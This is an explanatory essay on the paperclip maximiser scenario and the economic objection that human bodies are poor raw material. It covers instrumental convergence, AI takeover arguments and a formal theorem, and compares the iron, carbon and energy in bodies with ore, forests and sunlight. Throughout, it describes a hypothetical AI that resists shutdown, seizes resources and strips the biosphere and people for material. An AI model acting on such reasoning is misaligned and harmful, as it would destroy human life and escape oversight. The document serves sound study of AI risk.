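# Humans as a source of iron for paperclips: resource arguments about AI catastrophe

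## What is the paperclip scenario, and what is the economic objection to it?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a hypothetical AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. The AI becomes far more capable than people and turns the Earth into paperclips and machinery for making them, ending humanity in the process. Writers on AI risk have used the example since 2003 to argue that a machine can be catastrophic without malice. Many tellings add that the AI would use human bodies as raw material. The economic objection to this detail is that a body holds only a few grams of iron, steel is cheap, and factories already make paperclips efficiently, so a truly intelligent machine would have no reason to bother with people.

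### The scenario in 2003 and in 2008

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom is mainly concerned with what motives designers should give a superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first mentions paperclips when arguing that a superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. He later describes how a well-meaning team of programmers could bring this about by making a big mistake in designing the goal system. The resulting machine would transform "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

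The paper never mentions human bodies as a material. People in the scenario presumably die because Earth has been turned into an industrial plant, or because they got in the way. Bostrom notes separately that an unrivalled superintelligence could kill off other agents, persuade them, or block their interference.

The idea that an AI might use people for their atoms comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, describes an imagined AI that has acquired molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom. Yudkowsky supposed that the AI might need about a week to acquire it, or some 19,500 years of thinking for a mind running a million times faster than ours. The AI could then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal.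 People would not survive unless it considered the effect on living things when choosing the new arrangement. In a line that people have repeated ever since, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

In that passage, Yudkowsky was describing an AI that reworks everything within reach, including people, rather than one that selects humans as a good source of iron. The passage mentions neither paperclips nor iron.

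Later tellings combined the two texts. Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), an article on Bostrom's ideas, lists the atoms in human bodies among the things such an AI could use. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, gives the now familiar version, in which a paperclip company builds the AI and people must die because they consist of atoms and "atoms go into paperclips". The resource objection is mostly a response to this combined version.

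### The two theses behind the example

*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, names two theses that the paperclip example illustrates.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding the actions that lead to a given outcome. A machine could, for example, predict how many paperclips would result from each action open to it and perform the one with the highest count. Better predictions would make this machine more effective without giving it a reason to count something else. The goal seems too stupid for such a clever machine only if we judge it by human values such as life, love and variety, which the machine does not have.

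Bostrom argues that a paperclip maximiser would not decide its goal is pointless and drop it. An agent judges all its options, including changing its own goal, by the goals it has now. Switching from paperclips to something nobler would mean fewer paperclips, so the maximiser would not switch. He restricts the argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal and grants that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one. The thesis is also only about whether such a mind is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one.

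Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals (what they want for its own sake) would pursue the same instrumental goals (what they want only as a means), such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. Suppose one AI wants to eliminate cancer, another wants to make paperclips, and a third wants to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. More matter and energy would help all three, and each would fail if somebody switched it off too early. The Alignment Forum entry suggests that the mathematical AI might convert all available mass into computer processors. The thesis applies most strongly to unbounded goals, which an agent can always advance a little further with more resources.

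Instrumental convergence therefore gives an AI two separate motives for harming people: they own or occupy things it could use, and they might interfere with it. When Bostrom retold the scenario in 2014, he first mentioned that humans might switch the AI off, and then that their bodies contain atoms it could use. An argument about the value of human bodies, or even of human property, addresses only the resource motive.

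### Who invented it, and what it was for

Sources disagree about who came up with the example. The edit history of *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, shows three successive answers. Editors first credited Bostrom's 2003 paper, then conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky from about the same time, then a message Yudkowsky sent to the mailing list of the Extropians, a community enthusiastic about radically extending human life and abilities. The earliest message anyone has produced dates from 11 March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that summer but must have written it earlier, so the dates do not settle who had the idea first. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a chapter about Bostrom's career, credits Bostrom. It also reports that both men belonged to the Extropians and that Yudkowsky often wrote to Bostrom, so a clear answer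 looks unlikely.

A second disagreement is about what the example means, and it matters more for the economics. In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had misunderstood it. A few months later a baffled reader raised the complaint in a LessWrong post titled *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, pointing out that the supposed misunderstanding was in nearly every popular introduction to the subject. In the popular reading, someone tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too literally. Researchers call this an outer alignment failure, meaning that people gave the system the wrong goal. Yudkowsky says he meant an inner alignment failure, in which people aim at one goal and the training process produces another.

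On his account, nobody asked for paperclips. The developers wanted something sensible, but the system's internal processes produced a goal that looks random from outside, and tiny molecular shapes, a bit like paperclips, happened to satisfy it best. The new name, "squiggle maximiser", refers to these shapes.

Bostrom's original wording falls somewhere between the two readings. His programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, which is closer to outer failure, but his paper doesn't include the factory owner with an order to fill, who comes from the retellings. Ough describes a system tasked with improving a paperclip factory's output, and Hanania describes executives who hoped to go from one million paperclips a year to two million.

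The resource objection applies differently to the two readings. If an owner wanted office supplies, it is fair to ask what steel costs and how many paperclips anyone will buy. But if training has produced a goal of making molecular squiggles, there is no existing industry to compare with and no supplier to order from. There is also no particular reason to think that squiggles contain iron. Carbon might work just as well, in which case pricing only the iron in a human body would leave out the relevant element.

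### Four versions of the objection

According to the resource objection, a powerful AI would have no economic reason to kill people, because their bodies and property would be worth little to it. People argue for this in at least four ways, from different premises.

The most literal version of the objection is that human bodies are poor raw material. In the LessWrong post *The Utility of Human Atoms for the Paperclip Maximizer* (2018), Turchin repeated his earlier suggestion that human atoms are worth so little to an AI that "it will not kill humans for their atoms" if it has any argument, however tiny, for preserving them. Forum commenters often compare AI to humans, who dominate the globe but have not taken apart everything on it.

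The "if" in Turchin's sentence matters because a paperclip maximiser has no preference about whether people survive, so it would have a reason to preserve them only if they were useful. If they were not, using their atoms would still bring a very small gain, at least before subtracting the resources needed to collect them. Turchin makes an exception for an early AI, to which human atoms may be worth more than they ever will be later, because the surface of the Earth is its most available source of atoms. He allows that even a friendly AI might take people apart at this stage, if the sacrifice led to a larger number of sentient beings in the end.

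A second argument is that industry already makes paperclips from ore, cheaply and in huge numbers, so an AI that wanted more of them would do best to buy wire and improve the machines. Defenders of the scenario accept part of this. The LessWrong entry supposes that an AI of roughly human ability might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start manufacturing them, as an eccentric business would. But later in the entry, the AI has improved its own intelligence to get more paperclips, and the economy no longer constrains it. The argument from industry therefore needs a reason why a much stronger AI would keep buying materials and manufacturing paperclips.

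Others object that an AI could trade with people instead. People run mines, mills and power stations, and they would presumably supply an AI with steel in return for things it can provide easily. Economists' principle of comparative advantage says that two parties can both gain by trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Taking resources by force is risky and tends to wreck what is seized. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us* replies that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange people's atoms into better trading partners. The trade argument then depends on how capable the AI is and how humans compare with what it could build in their place.

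Finally, the solar system holds far more metal and energy than the surface of one planet, and there are other stars beyond it. An AI strong enough to overpower humanity could presumably reach these resources, so objectors ask why it would fight over the Earth's small share. But in Bostrom's scenario, the AI takes the Earth first and then moves on to space. Abundance elsewhere does not by itself explain why a maximiser would leave the nearest matter alone. An objector also has to argue that leaving it alone takes fewer resources, is safer, or is useful in some other way.

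These arguments concern two different kinds of AI. Buying wire and trading with people make sense for an AI constrained by owners, prices and police, while the contents of the asteroid belt matter only to one that has escaped most of those constraints. People can easily switch from one to the other mid-discussion and cite wholesale steel prices as evidence about a superintelligence that could dismantle planets.

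### Which claim is the objection aimed at?

Critics also draw quite different conclusions from the objection. At least four claims could be its target:

1. An AI would kill people in order to use their atoms.
2. An AI would kill people, for whatever reason.
3. AI would take control. A takeover, in this sense, means misaligned AI systems (systems with goals that their developers did not intend) gaining effectively all power over human affairs.
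4. Advanced AI is dangerous.

An AI able to kill everyone for their atoms would have more or less taken control already, and a takeover would certainly be dangerous. But an AI might also take over and let people live, or kill them for reasons unrelated to what their bodies contain. The Alignment Forum entry describes a case of the second kind in its opening paragraphs, where the AI destroys humanity as a side effect of consuming resources that people need to survive. Showing that human atoms are worthless therefore refutes the claim that an AI would kill people for their atoms, but not the broader claims that it might kill them, take over or be dangerous.

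Turchin's sentence is only about atoms. Another LessWrong post, *Are we too confident about unaligned AGI killing off humanity?*, addresses the broader claim that an AI would kill everyone. Its author thinks that the first self-improving AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities or better) will very likely arrive before 2030, and that people are unlikely to have solved the alignment problem by then. He accepts that human atoms are useful, but doubts that extinction follows with near certainty. He would put the probability at perhaps 90 per cent, where others seem to imply 99.9999.

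Hanania disputes the claim about takeover without relying on the price of iron. He argues that extra intelligence brings steeply diminishing returns, because most problems are either too easy or too hard for it to make much difference. An AI can't practise world politics the way a chess program practises chess, because nobody has an exact copy of world politics, and testing a model of it would require the control that the AI is trying to gain. He suggests that a paperclip maximiser would understand this and settle for making its company more efficient. The argument from industry also concludes that the AI would stay in the factory, but Hanania's reason is that conquest is too hard, whatever it might be worth. He calls his own confidence "pretty low", and one of his readers replied that an AI could engineer a deadly disease and would not need to outwit any politicians.

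*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents an economic argument against AI takeover. It models a "paperclip apocalypse", in which a paperclip AGI appropriates all available resources. To gain more power, the AGI in the model has to switch on a second AI that specialises in accumulating it. If humans cannot control an AI more powerful than themselves, the paperclip AGI cannot control its powerful offspring either, so it refrains from creating one. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, a plain-language version, says that the AI faces the same control problem as humans. The conclusion no longer follows if the AI can add to its own power without creating a separate agent, or if it has solved the control problem that its makers could not. The objection concerns control rather than resources, so it would be the same however much iron human bodies contained.

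## How much iron, carbon and energy is in a human body?

An adult human body contains about four grams of iron, 16 kilograms of carbon and roughly as much energy as 30 kilograms of firewood. Objectors usually count only the iron, but whether a body is poor material depends on what the AI is short of and on the net yield, which is the value of a resource to its user minus the value of whatever is used up in extracting it.

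### Iron

A 70-kilogram man contains about 3.7 grams of iron, according to a teaching page from the University of Utah. Almost 70 per cent of this iron is in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. KnowledgeDoor's reference table *Element Abundances in the Human Body* gives 4.2 grams for a man of the same weight. A small steel paperclip weighs about a gram, so a person's iron would make about four.

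If each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people had as much iron as the 70-kilogram man, 3.7 grams, the total would be about 30,000 tonnes. This is an overestimate, since many people are children. The world's steelworks produced 1,848.9 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, according to the World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). That is about 3,500 tonnes a minute, so they produce a mass of steel equal to all the iron in human bodies in just under nine minutes. With the higher figure of 4.2 grams per person, it takes nearly ten. S&P Global (2026) reported that output fell by only 0.7 per cent in the first half of 2026.

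Iron also makes up only about 50 parts per million of the body by weight. It makes up about 5 per cent of the Earth's crust, so ordinary rock is roughly a thousand times richer in iron than a person is, and a 75-gram pebble of average rock contains about as much iron as an adult. Commercial ore is richer still. *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, gives an average 2025 price of about $99 a tonne for ore that is 62 per cent iron. At that price, ore containing as much iron as one person costs about six-hundredths of a cent, and ore containing as much as all 8.2 billion people costs less than $5 million. Collecting and processing their bodies would very likely cost more.

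An AI would not run short of ore for a long time. Tuck puts world reserves, meaning deposits that companies could mine profitably today, at 87 billion tonnes of contained iron, nearly three million times the amount in all human bodies. Known and estimated resources of all grades contain over 260 billion tonnes. Ordinary rock also contains iron, and a cube of it 60 metres on each side would hold as much as all of humanity.

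An AI short of iron would get far more from the steel in things like cars than from human bodies. Worldsteel's annual figures for 2011 to 2025 total about 26.5 billion tonnes of steel, or 3.2 tonnes for each person now alive. This is only a rough guide to how much steel is in use, because some of it has since been scrapped and recycled into new steel, and the total leaves out older steel in bridges and buildings that are still standing. Even so, a person's share of this recent steel contains nearly 900,000 times as much iron as their body.

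So the objection is right about iron, by a margin so large that no plausible correction to the inputs would matter.

### Carbon

Carbon makes up almost a quarter of the body's weight. KnowledgeDoor gives 16 kilograms for a 70-kilogram man, which comes to about 0.13 billion tonnes for 8.2 billion people. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates less than half as much carbon in all humans, 0.06 billion tonnes.

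The two figures differ because the average person, counting children, weighs much less than 70 kilograms, and because Bar-On and colleagues used a lower carbon content. According to *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, a later paper that draws on their estimates, they assumed that carbon makes up 15 per cent of an animal's live weight, compared with 23 per cent in the 70-kilogram man. At 50 kilograms per person and 15 per cent carbon, today's population would contain just over 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon.

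Bar-On and colleagues estimate that life on Earth contains 550 billion tonnes of carbon, 450 billion of it in plants. By their figures, humans account for about one part in 9,000 of the total, less than livestock do.

The table below compares these amounts with the Earth's other stores of carbon. Most of the figures for non-living stores come from *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000), which analyzes hypothetical machines that feed on living matter.

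| Store | Carbon (billion tonnes) | Also a fuel? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 0.06 to 0.13 | Yes | Bar-On and colleagues; KnowledgeDoor |
| Livestock | 0.1 | Yes | Bar-On and colleagues |
| All living things | 550 | Yes | Bar-On and colleagues |
| Petroleum | 100 to 300 | Yes | Freitas |
| Atmosphere | about 900 | No | Calculated from today's carbon dioxide level |
| Coal | 10,000 to 20,000 | Yes | Freitas |
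| Methane under the seabed | 10,000 to 20,000 | Yes | Freitas |
| Carbon dioxide in seawater | 38,000 | No | Freitas |
| Carbonates in the crust | about 10 million | No | Freitas |

Freitas's figure of 520 billion tonnes for the carbon in the atmosphere is too low. The carbon dioxide concentration he cites, 362 parts per million, corresponds to about 770 billion tonnes of carbon. One gets his figure only by treating parts per million by volume as parts per million by weight. The concentration has since passed 420 parts per million, which corresponds to the 900 billion tonnes in the table.

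Coal alone contains around 100,000 times as much carbon as people do. The world's energy sector emitted 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). About 9.8 billion tonnes of that was carbon, so every two to five days, power stations, vehicles and factories release as much carbon as all human bodies contain.

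Carbon is about 700 times more concentrated in a human body than in crustal rock, while iron is about a thousand times less concentrated. If an AI had only rocks and people to choose from, people would be an excellent source of carbon. In practice it could also use trees, coal seams and gas fields, which hold far more carbon. People are therefore a poor source of carbon because all of them together contain so little of it, even though its concentration in each body is high.

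The carbon in air, seawater and carbonate rock has already combined with oxygen (see the third column of the table), so anyone building with it would first have to use energy to remove the oxygen. The carbon in wood, coal and flesh can still burn.

### Energy

The best available estimate of the energy in a human body comes from *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* (Cole, 2017), which combined published chemical analyses of four men to calculate the food value of each part of the body. Counting only fat and protein, a man weighing 66 kilograms contained about 143,800 kilocalories, more than a third of which was in 8.7 kilograms of fatty tissue.

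That is about 600 megajoules (a megajoule is a million joules), the energy released by burning 32 kilograms of dry wood. For 8.2 billion such men, the total would be 4.9 exajoules (an exajoule is a million million megajoules). The real total must be lower, since Cole estimates that a boy under four has less than a tenth of an adult's food value. The Energy Institute puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, so the energy in all human bodies would run the present economy for at most three days. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 175,000 million million watts, which is enough to deliver 4.9 exajoules in 28 seconds.

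These totals are small for a whole species, but a body is worth much more as fuel than as iron, even for making paperclips. The 600 megajoules in a body is only about as much energy as a sack of coal holds. Steelmakers use about 21 gigajoules of energy per tonne of crude steel, according to worldsteel. If a steelworks could use the body's energy as effectively as its ordinary supply, it could make nearly 29 kilograms of steel, or about 29,000 one-gram paperclips. The body's own iron would make four, so counting only the iron understates what a body could contribute by a factor of several thousand.

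Not all of that energy would be available, because a body is mostly water and evaporating 40 kilograms of it takes about 100 megajoules, a sixth of the total. Catching and transporting people would take more energy. Cole makes a similar point about prehistoric hunters. The muscle of one man would feed a group of 25 for about half a day, while a mammoth's would feed them for 60 days. Hunters did eat hares, birds and fish, which provide much less food than a person, but a person can fight, run and think of ways to escape. Cole therefore doubts that people hunted one another mainly for the calories. This is a version of the resource objection in which the prey is as clever as the hunter, and it depends as much on the difficulty of the hunt as on the amount of food. A machine far more capable than people might need much less effort to catch them.

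### Is burning the biosphere worth ten days of sunlight?

Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, argues that an AI indifferent to human survival would still have a use for the biosphere as fuel. He says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, though he is quoting the figure from memory and has not done the calculation for years.

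This is easy to check for land. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that living things on land contain 470 billion tonnes of carbon. Dry plant matter weighs about twice as much as the carbon in it, the conversion factor used in *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, which gives 940 billion tonnes of dry matter. Most of it is plant material, and much of that is wood, for which Freitas gives 19 megajoules per kilogram. Applying that figure to all the dry matter gives about 18,000 exajoules, or about 120 megajoules per square metre over 148 million square kilometres of land.

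The result depends on where one measures the sunlight. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, about 340 watts per square metre arrive at the top of the atmosphere, or 30 megajoules a day. At that rate, the biosphere on land holds as much energy as four days of sunlight. But only a little over half of the sunlight gets through the air and clouds, so a square metre of ground receives about 16 megajoules a day. The energy in the biosphere on land equals between seven and eight days of the sunlight that reaches the ground.

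Over the whole globe the ratio is much lower. The sea covers 71 per cent of the planet but has only about 6 billion tonnes of carbon in living things. Life on land and in the sea together holds an average of 36 megajoules per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is little more than one day of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, or just over two days at the surface. This leaves out microbes deep underground, which would raise the ratio slightly but would be hard to collect and burn.

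Soares's figure is therefore somewhat high for land and several times too high for the planet as a whole. Freitas reached the same tenfold ratio for land in 2000. His estimate of the energy in living matter, about 100 megajoules per square metre, is close to the one above, but he compared it with only the visible part of sunlight over an eight-hour day, at most about 10 megajoules. Counting only visible light makes sense for a machine that can use nothing else, but a collector that also absorbed heat would have more energy available.

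A more serious limitation is that the biosphere can be burned only once. Solar collectors covering the same land would produce as much energy in about a week, assuming similar losses, and would then keep producing it. Burning the biosphere could therefore give an AI a head start, but not a lasting source of power.

Burning the biosphere would still give an AI a large head start by human standards. All the living matter on the Earth's surface contains about as much energy as the world now supplies in 30 years, and humans account for three days of that. About two-thirds of the energy is in tree trunks and other stems, so the AI would mostly be burning forests. Freitas's total for the biosphere, about 100,000 exajoules, is more than five times as high because he started from an older estimate with twice as much living carbon and applied the energy content of dry wood to living matter, which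 is full of water.

### Why carbon could matter more than iron

Freitas did these calculations to estimate how fast a runaway population of tiny self-copying robots could consume the living world. People often call this scenario "grey goo"; he calls it global ecophagy, meaning the eating of the environment. His figures for these hypothetical robots come from theoretical designs. The figures are useful here because they show what an AI with molecular nanotechnology, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, might need as raw material.

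The designs Freitas examined consist largely of diamondoid, a stiff, diamond-like form of carbon. Carbon makes up 20 to 58 per cent of their weight, and the rest is oxygen, hydrogen, silicon, phosphorus, nitrogen, fluorine and sulphur. The designs contain no iron, so the price of steel would not indicate how much a human body is worth as material for them.

A body would also be an imperfect feedstock for them. Some of the designs are more than half silicon, which makes up 28 per cent of the Earth's crust but only 0.03 per cent of a body. Sulphur is the worst bottleneck. The designs need about 4 to 8 per cent sulphur, and a body contains only 0.2 per cent, although that is more than rock does. Freitas estimates that collecting enough sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, although a change of design might avoid the problem.

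He describes biomass as "a valuable ore to be mined for carbon and energy", and it is distinctive in his analysis because it supplies the two together. Rock is a poor power source because the natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of it gives off hundreds of billions of times less power than the same volume of working nanomachines would need. Coal and oil also contain both carbon and energy, but they lie underground, away from the oxygen needed to burn them. Forests have oxygen around them, and burning the entire biosphere would use up at most about half a per cent of the atmosphere's supply.

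The carbon in a body cannot serve fully as both fuel and building material, because carbon that a machine burns for power escapes as carbon dioxide and cannot become part of a new machine. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of nanomachinery would take about 100 megajoules. Turning all 16 kilograms of carbon in a body into machinery would then take 1,600 megajoules, but the body contains only about 600. The rest would have to come from sunlight or some other source. The biosphere as a whole has the same deficit, and Freitas accepts that its chemical energy might not be enough to convert it completely. Far more efficient machines would remove the deficit. In theory they might need only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

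The same assumption limits the speed. Robots that copied themselves every 100 seconds could in principle convert the biosphere in about two hours if nothing else constrained them. But all the energy they used would end up as waste heat in their surroundings, and at that pace it would cook the living matter they fed on. Freitas calculated that the robots would need about 20 months if they kept the extra warming to about 4°C. With the lower estimate of living carbon from Bar-On and colleagues, the same formula gives about ten months.

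Freitas also considered machines that would not need living matter as a raw material. Some might operate on the seabed and take carbon from methane. Others might float in the air and build themselves from carbon dioxide, water vapour, nitrogen and oxygen. The computer scientist Hal Finney doubted the idea of airborne machines in a mailing-list message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), because most large designs at the time needed some metals or other heavier atoms. Another type might sit on bare rock, run on sunlight, and consist of silicon, aluminium, titanium, oxygen and iron. These machines could use iron, but the rock would be a far better source of it than any human body. Freitas estimates that they would need about 2.6 years of sunlight to equal the mass of the biosphere, even if they spread over the land optimally.

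None of these designs would give an AI a reason to seek out people in particular. For machines that fed on living matter, human bodies would make up about one part in 9,000 of the available carbon, scattered among forests, crops and cattle. That small share does not show whether the machines would avoid people.

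## Would a maximiser stop at the cheap sources?

A maximiser probably wouldn't stop at the easiest sources if more material always served its goal. A mining company that owns a rich deposit and a poor one starts with the rich one, but may still mine the poor one later. Bodies are a worse source of iron than ore and a smaller source of carbon than forests. These comparisons suggest when an AI might use bodies, but not whether it would. To leave them alone for economic reasons, the AI would have to expect to lose more than it gained by using them.

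### Harvesting both

In *But why would the AI kill us* (2023), Soares responds to people who ask why an AI wouldn't leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids. He argues that an AI with no preference about human survival could harvest both the biosphere and the Sun, so it wouldn't have to choose between them. It would only need to know whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract. One reader added that the AI could burn the biosphere first and then put solar panels on the cleared land.

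An AI has to choose between sources of iron only when they need the same scarce thing, such as machinery. If it has a single excavator, digging a poor deposit means giving up the ore it could have dug from a richer one. It gives up much less if it can build more excavators from what it digs up.

Distance also weakens the argument from asteroids. In the online supplement to their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the AI would start on Earth and would lose time if it refused to use the planet (*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*). The asteroids may contain more accessible metal, but the Earth's is closer, so the AI might well use the Earth first. Another page, *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, draws a parallel with people, who evolved on the surface with no particular interest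 in what lay a hundred metres down. They dug giant pit mines anyway, because metal helped them get other things they wanted.

### A theorem about indifference

Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already put the argument in mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their model divides the universe into regions. An agent allocates resources to each region and acts there, which may change the region's state and may produce more resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds these values up, and chooses a plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally.

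The proof relies on a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that gives back everything the agent puts in and also produces something extra. The term is meant to capture things like solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. The formal definition is stricter, since every step has to return what went into it.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, the region offers a cheap lunch, and the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. A plan that leaves the region alone gives up the better result elsewhere and gains nothing in return, because the agent values all the region's states equally.

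The result also covers an agent that cares a little about the region. Such an agent will still take the resources if it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose by changing the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the much larger supply of energy elsewhere is "not sufficient" to show that the AI would ignore people. They say one would have to argue that stripping the region where people live would use more resources than it yielded. They consider this implausible, and cite Freitas's figures for the energy in biomass and sunlight.

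The logic is sound, but the theorem assumes that a cheap lunch exists, and according to the resource objection, human bodies don't offer one. The model also counts only the final state of the universe, so the agent isn't penalised for delay. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge as a further limitation that their agent always finds the best plan. A real system with limited computing power might never find a way to strip a region for a net gain in resources.

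### The net-yield condition

For a single source, the condition for using it is

v·m − c > 0

where v is the value of one unit of the material to the AI, m is the quantity, and c is the full cost of extracting it. The full cost includes energy, machinery and transport, but also any resistance from people and any delay to the AI's other projects.

The value v depends on what else is available. As long as an AI can buy all the steel it can use, an extra gram of iron is worth only what a gram costs from a supplier. Once the better sources have run out, an extra gram is worth whatever the AI can make from it. (If the AI's goal could be fully satisfied, v would eventually fall to zero.)

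Iron is cheap today. Reinforcing bar in China cost an average of $467 a tonne in late November 2026, according to SteelOrbis' market report *NBS* (2026). At that price, the 3.7 grams of iron in an adult are worth 0.17 cents, and the iron in all 8.2 billion people is worth about $14 million. More expensive steel makes little difference. China's finished steel exports averaged $726 a tonne in October, according to SteelOrbis' *CISA* (2026), which would make a person's iron worth 0.27 cents. Hot-rolled coil in the American Midwest cost $1,301 a tonne in August, according to SMM's *Notice on the Correction of US Hot-Rolled Coil Prices* (2026), which would make it worth 0.48 cents.

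The table compares four ways of getting a tonne of iron, which is worth $467 at the Chinese price. The ore price comes from Tuck. The scrap price comes from SteelOrbis' *Turkey's scrap imports rise 4.4 percent in January-October 2026* (2026), which reports that Turkey paid $635 million for 1.62 million tonnes in October. The cost of one dollar per body is a deliberately low assumption.

| Source | Amount needed for a tonne of iron | Cost with present technology | Net yield |
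|---|---|---|---|
| Ore | 1.6 tonnes | $160, plus smelting | Positive |
| Scrap | A little over a tonne | About $400, plus melting | Positive |
| Asteroids | At least one space mission | Probably billions of dollars | Negative |
| Human bodies | 270,000 adults | $270,000 at a dollar each | Negative |

The prices come from different countries, so the gaps between them are not profit margins. But steelmakers would not keep buying ore and scrap in enormous quantities if they usually lost money on them.

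Even a dollar spent per body would be almost 600 times what the iron is worth. A machine that cost only a dollar an hour to run would have about six seconds to find a person, catch them and extract their iron before it made a loss. The objection therefore succeeds fully for iron and present technology. An AI that had to pay today's costs would not harvest human bodies for their iron, even if it were indifferent to human life.

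### What could change the sign?

The asteroid row of the table could change with better mining technology. Centauri Dreams' *Robotic Asteroid Mining* (2017) describes a company's plan to build robots that would mine asteroids and use the material to make more mining robots. If this worked, a small investment could grow into an enormous industry, and the cost of the first mission would be spread over everything that followed.

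In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Centauri Dreams, 2026), a metallurgist suspects that self-copying machines are much harder to build than such growth calculations suggest. One problem is "process-chain closure", meaning that the machines would have to produce every material and tool needed to copy themselves. Another is that materials age. The metallurgist invites anyone who disagrees to supply a flowsheet, but doesn't claim that physics forbids such machines.

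Scarcity could also make a poor source worth using, but this seems unlikely for the iron in bodies. At a processing cost of one dollar per body, extraction would break even only if iron rose to $270,000 a tonne. Ordinary rock would become a profitable source of iron long before that. An AI would have to mine most of the planet's accessible rock before it ran short enough of iron to want people's, and probably nobody would survive that much mining.

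Using the whole body makes a bigger difference. A body could supply about 500 megajoules of heat, after subtracting the energy needed to dry it. If heat is worth one cent per kilowatt-hour, roughly what it costs from coal, that energy is worth $1.39, or 800 times the value of the body's iron. The machine that costs a dollar an hour would then break even at 83 minutes per person instead of six seconds.

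An AI that still depended on human power stations and repair crews would gain far too little from this to justify the risk. People would fight back, and the AI could lose everything it had for some poor-quality fuel. But if people could no longer defend themselves, or if the AI had already killed them for some other reason, it would face almost no resistance. It would only have to collect and process the bodies, and 83 minutes might be plenty.

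Technology could also reduce the effort required. For machines like the ones Freitas analysed, which would consume living matter wherever they found it, processing a person would take little more effort than processing a tree of the same weight, and avoiding people might even take extra effort.

### "It will just use all of them"

The two sides can talk past each other, as in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. A list of short replies to common arguments against worrying about AI mentioned that an AI could use human atoms as raw material. A commenter wrote that this point always made him cringe, because most atoms are far easier to get than those in humans, who can run away or defend themselves. He thought an AI was more likely to kill people by disrupting their food production, or because it saw them as a threat.

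Someone replied that it doesn't matter which atoms are easiest to access, because the AI "will just use all of them". The first commenter said he meant the immediate cause of death. An AI would probably first take apart the things people need to survive, so people would already be dead by the time it wanted their atoms.

Both could be right, since one was describing how people would die and the other what would eventually happen to their remains. Then a third participant pointed out that the answer depends on speed. He had always imagined the atoms argument with swarms of tiny robots converting the whole Earth into computing hardware within hours. Nobody would then have time to starve, and the order in which the AI used its sources would hardly matter.

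The first commenter then partly retracted his objection. He still thought it most likely that an AI would kill people because they were a threat, and somewhat likely that it would do so by using up their resources or environment. He considered instant conversion of all matter less likely, but "still not unlikely". He also defended his fussiness, arguing that people who hear a surprising claim will check some detail of it and stop believing the rest if that detail seems wrong.

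He was right to retract only part of it. "It will just use all of them" is true only of atoms with a positive net yield. The reply was based on the assumption that every atom in a human body has one, which is doubtful without something like the third participant's robots.

### Is such thorough disassembly possible?

Eric Drexler, who made the idea of runaway self-copying machines famous in 1986, later played down the danger. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports his view that such machines are physically possible, but that molecular manufacturing does not need them. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, also thinks that somebody would have to design them deliberately, and considers it highly uncertain whether anyone could. This makes accidents less worrying, but an AI might have a reason to design such machines.

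The most detailed case against microscopic self-copying machines is *grey goo is unlikely* (2023), by bhauth, a blogger with a background in chemistry. It considers machines that would work differently from living cells and outperform them, and argues that every proposed advantage either fails or already exists in biology. Building diamond atom by atom at ordinary temperatures, for example, requires extremely reactive chemicals and a high vacuum, but something the size of a cell would leak, and pumping the gas out again would take too much energy. Tiny robotic arms would need flexible molecules like enzymes to control chemical reactions, but at room temperature these molecules shake too violently for an arm to position anything precisely. Iron is also an obstacle. A shortage of it often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, which need only traces, so a machine made mostly of iron would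 be far more limited.

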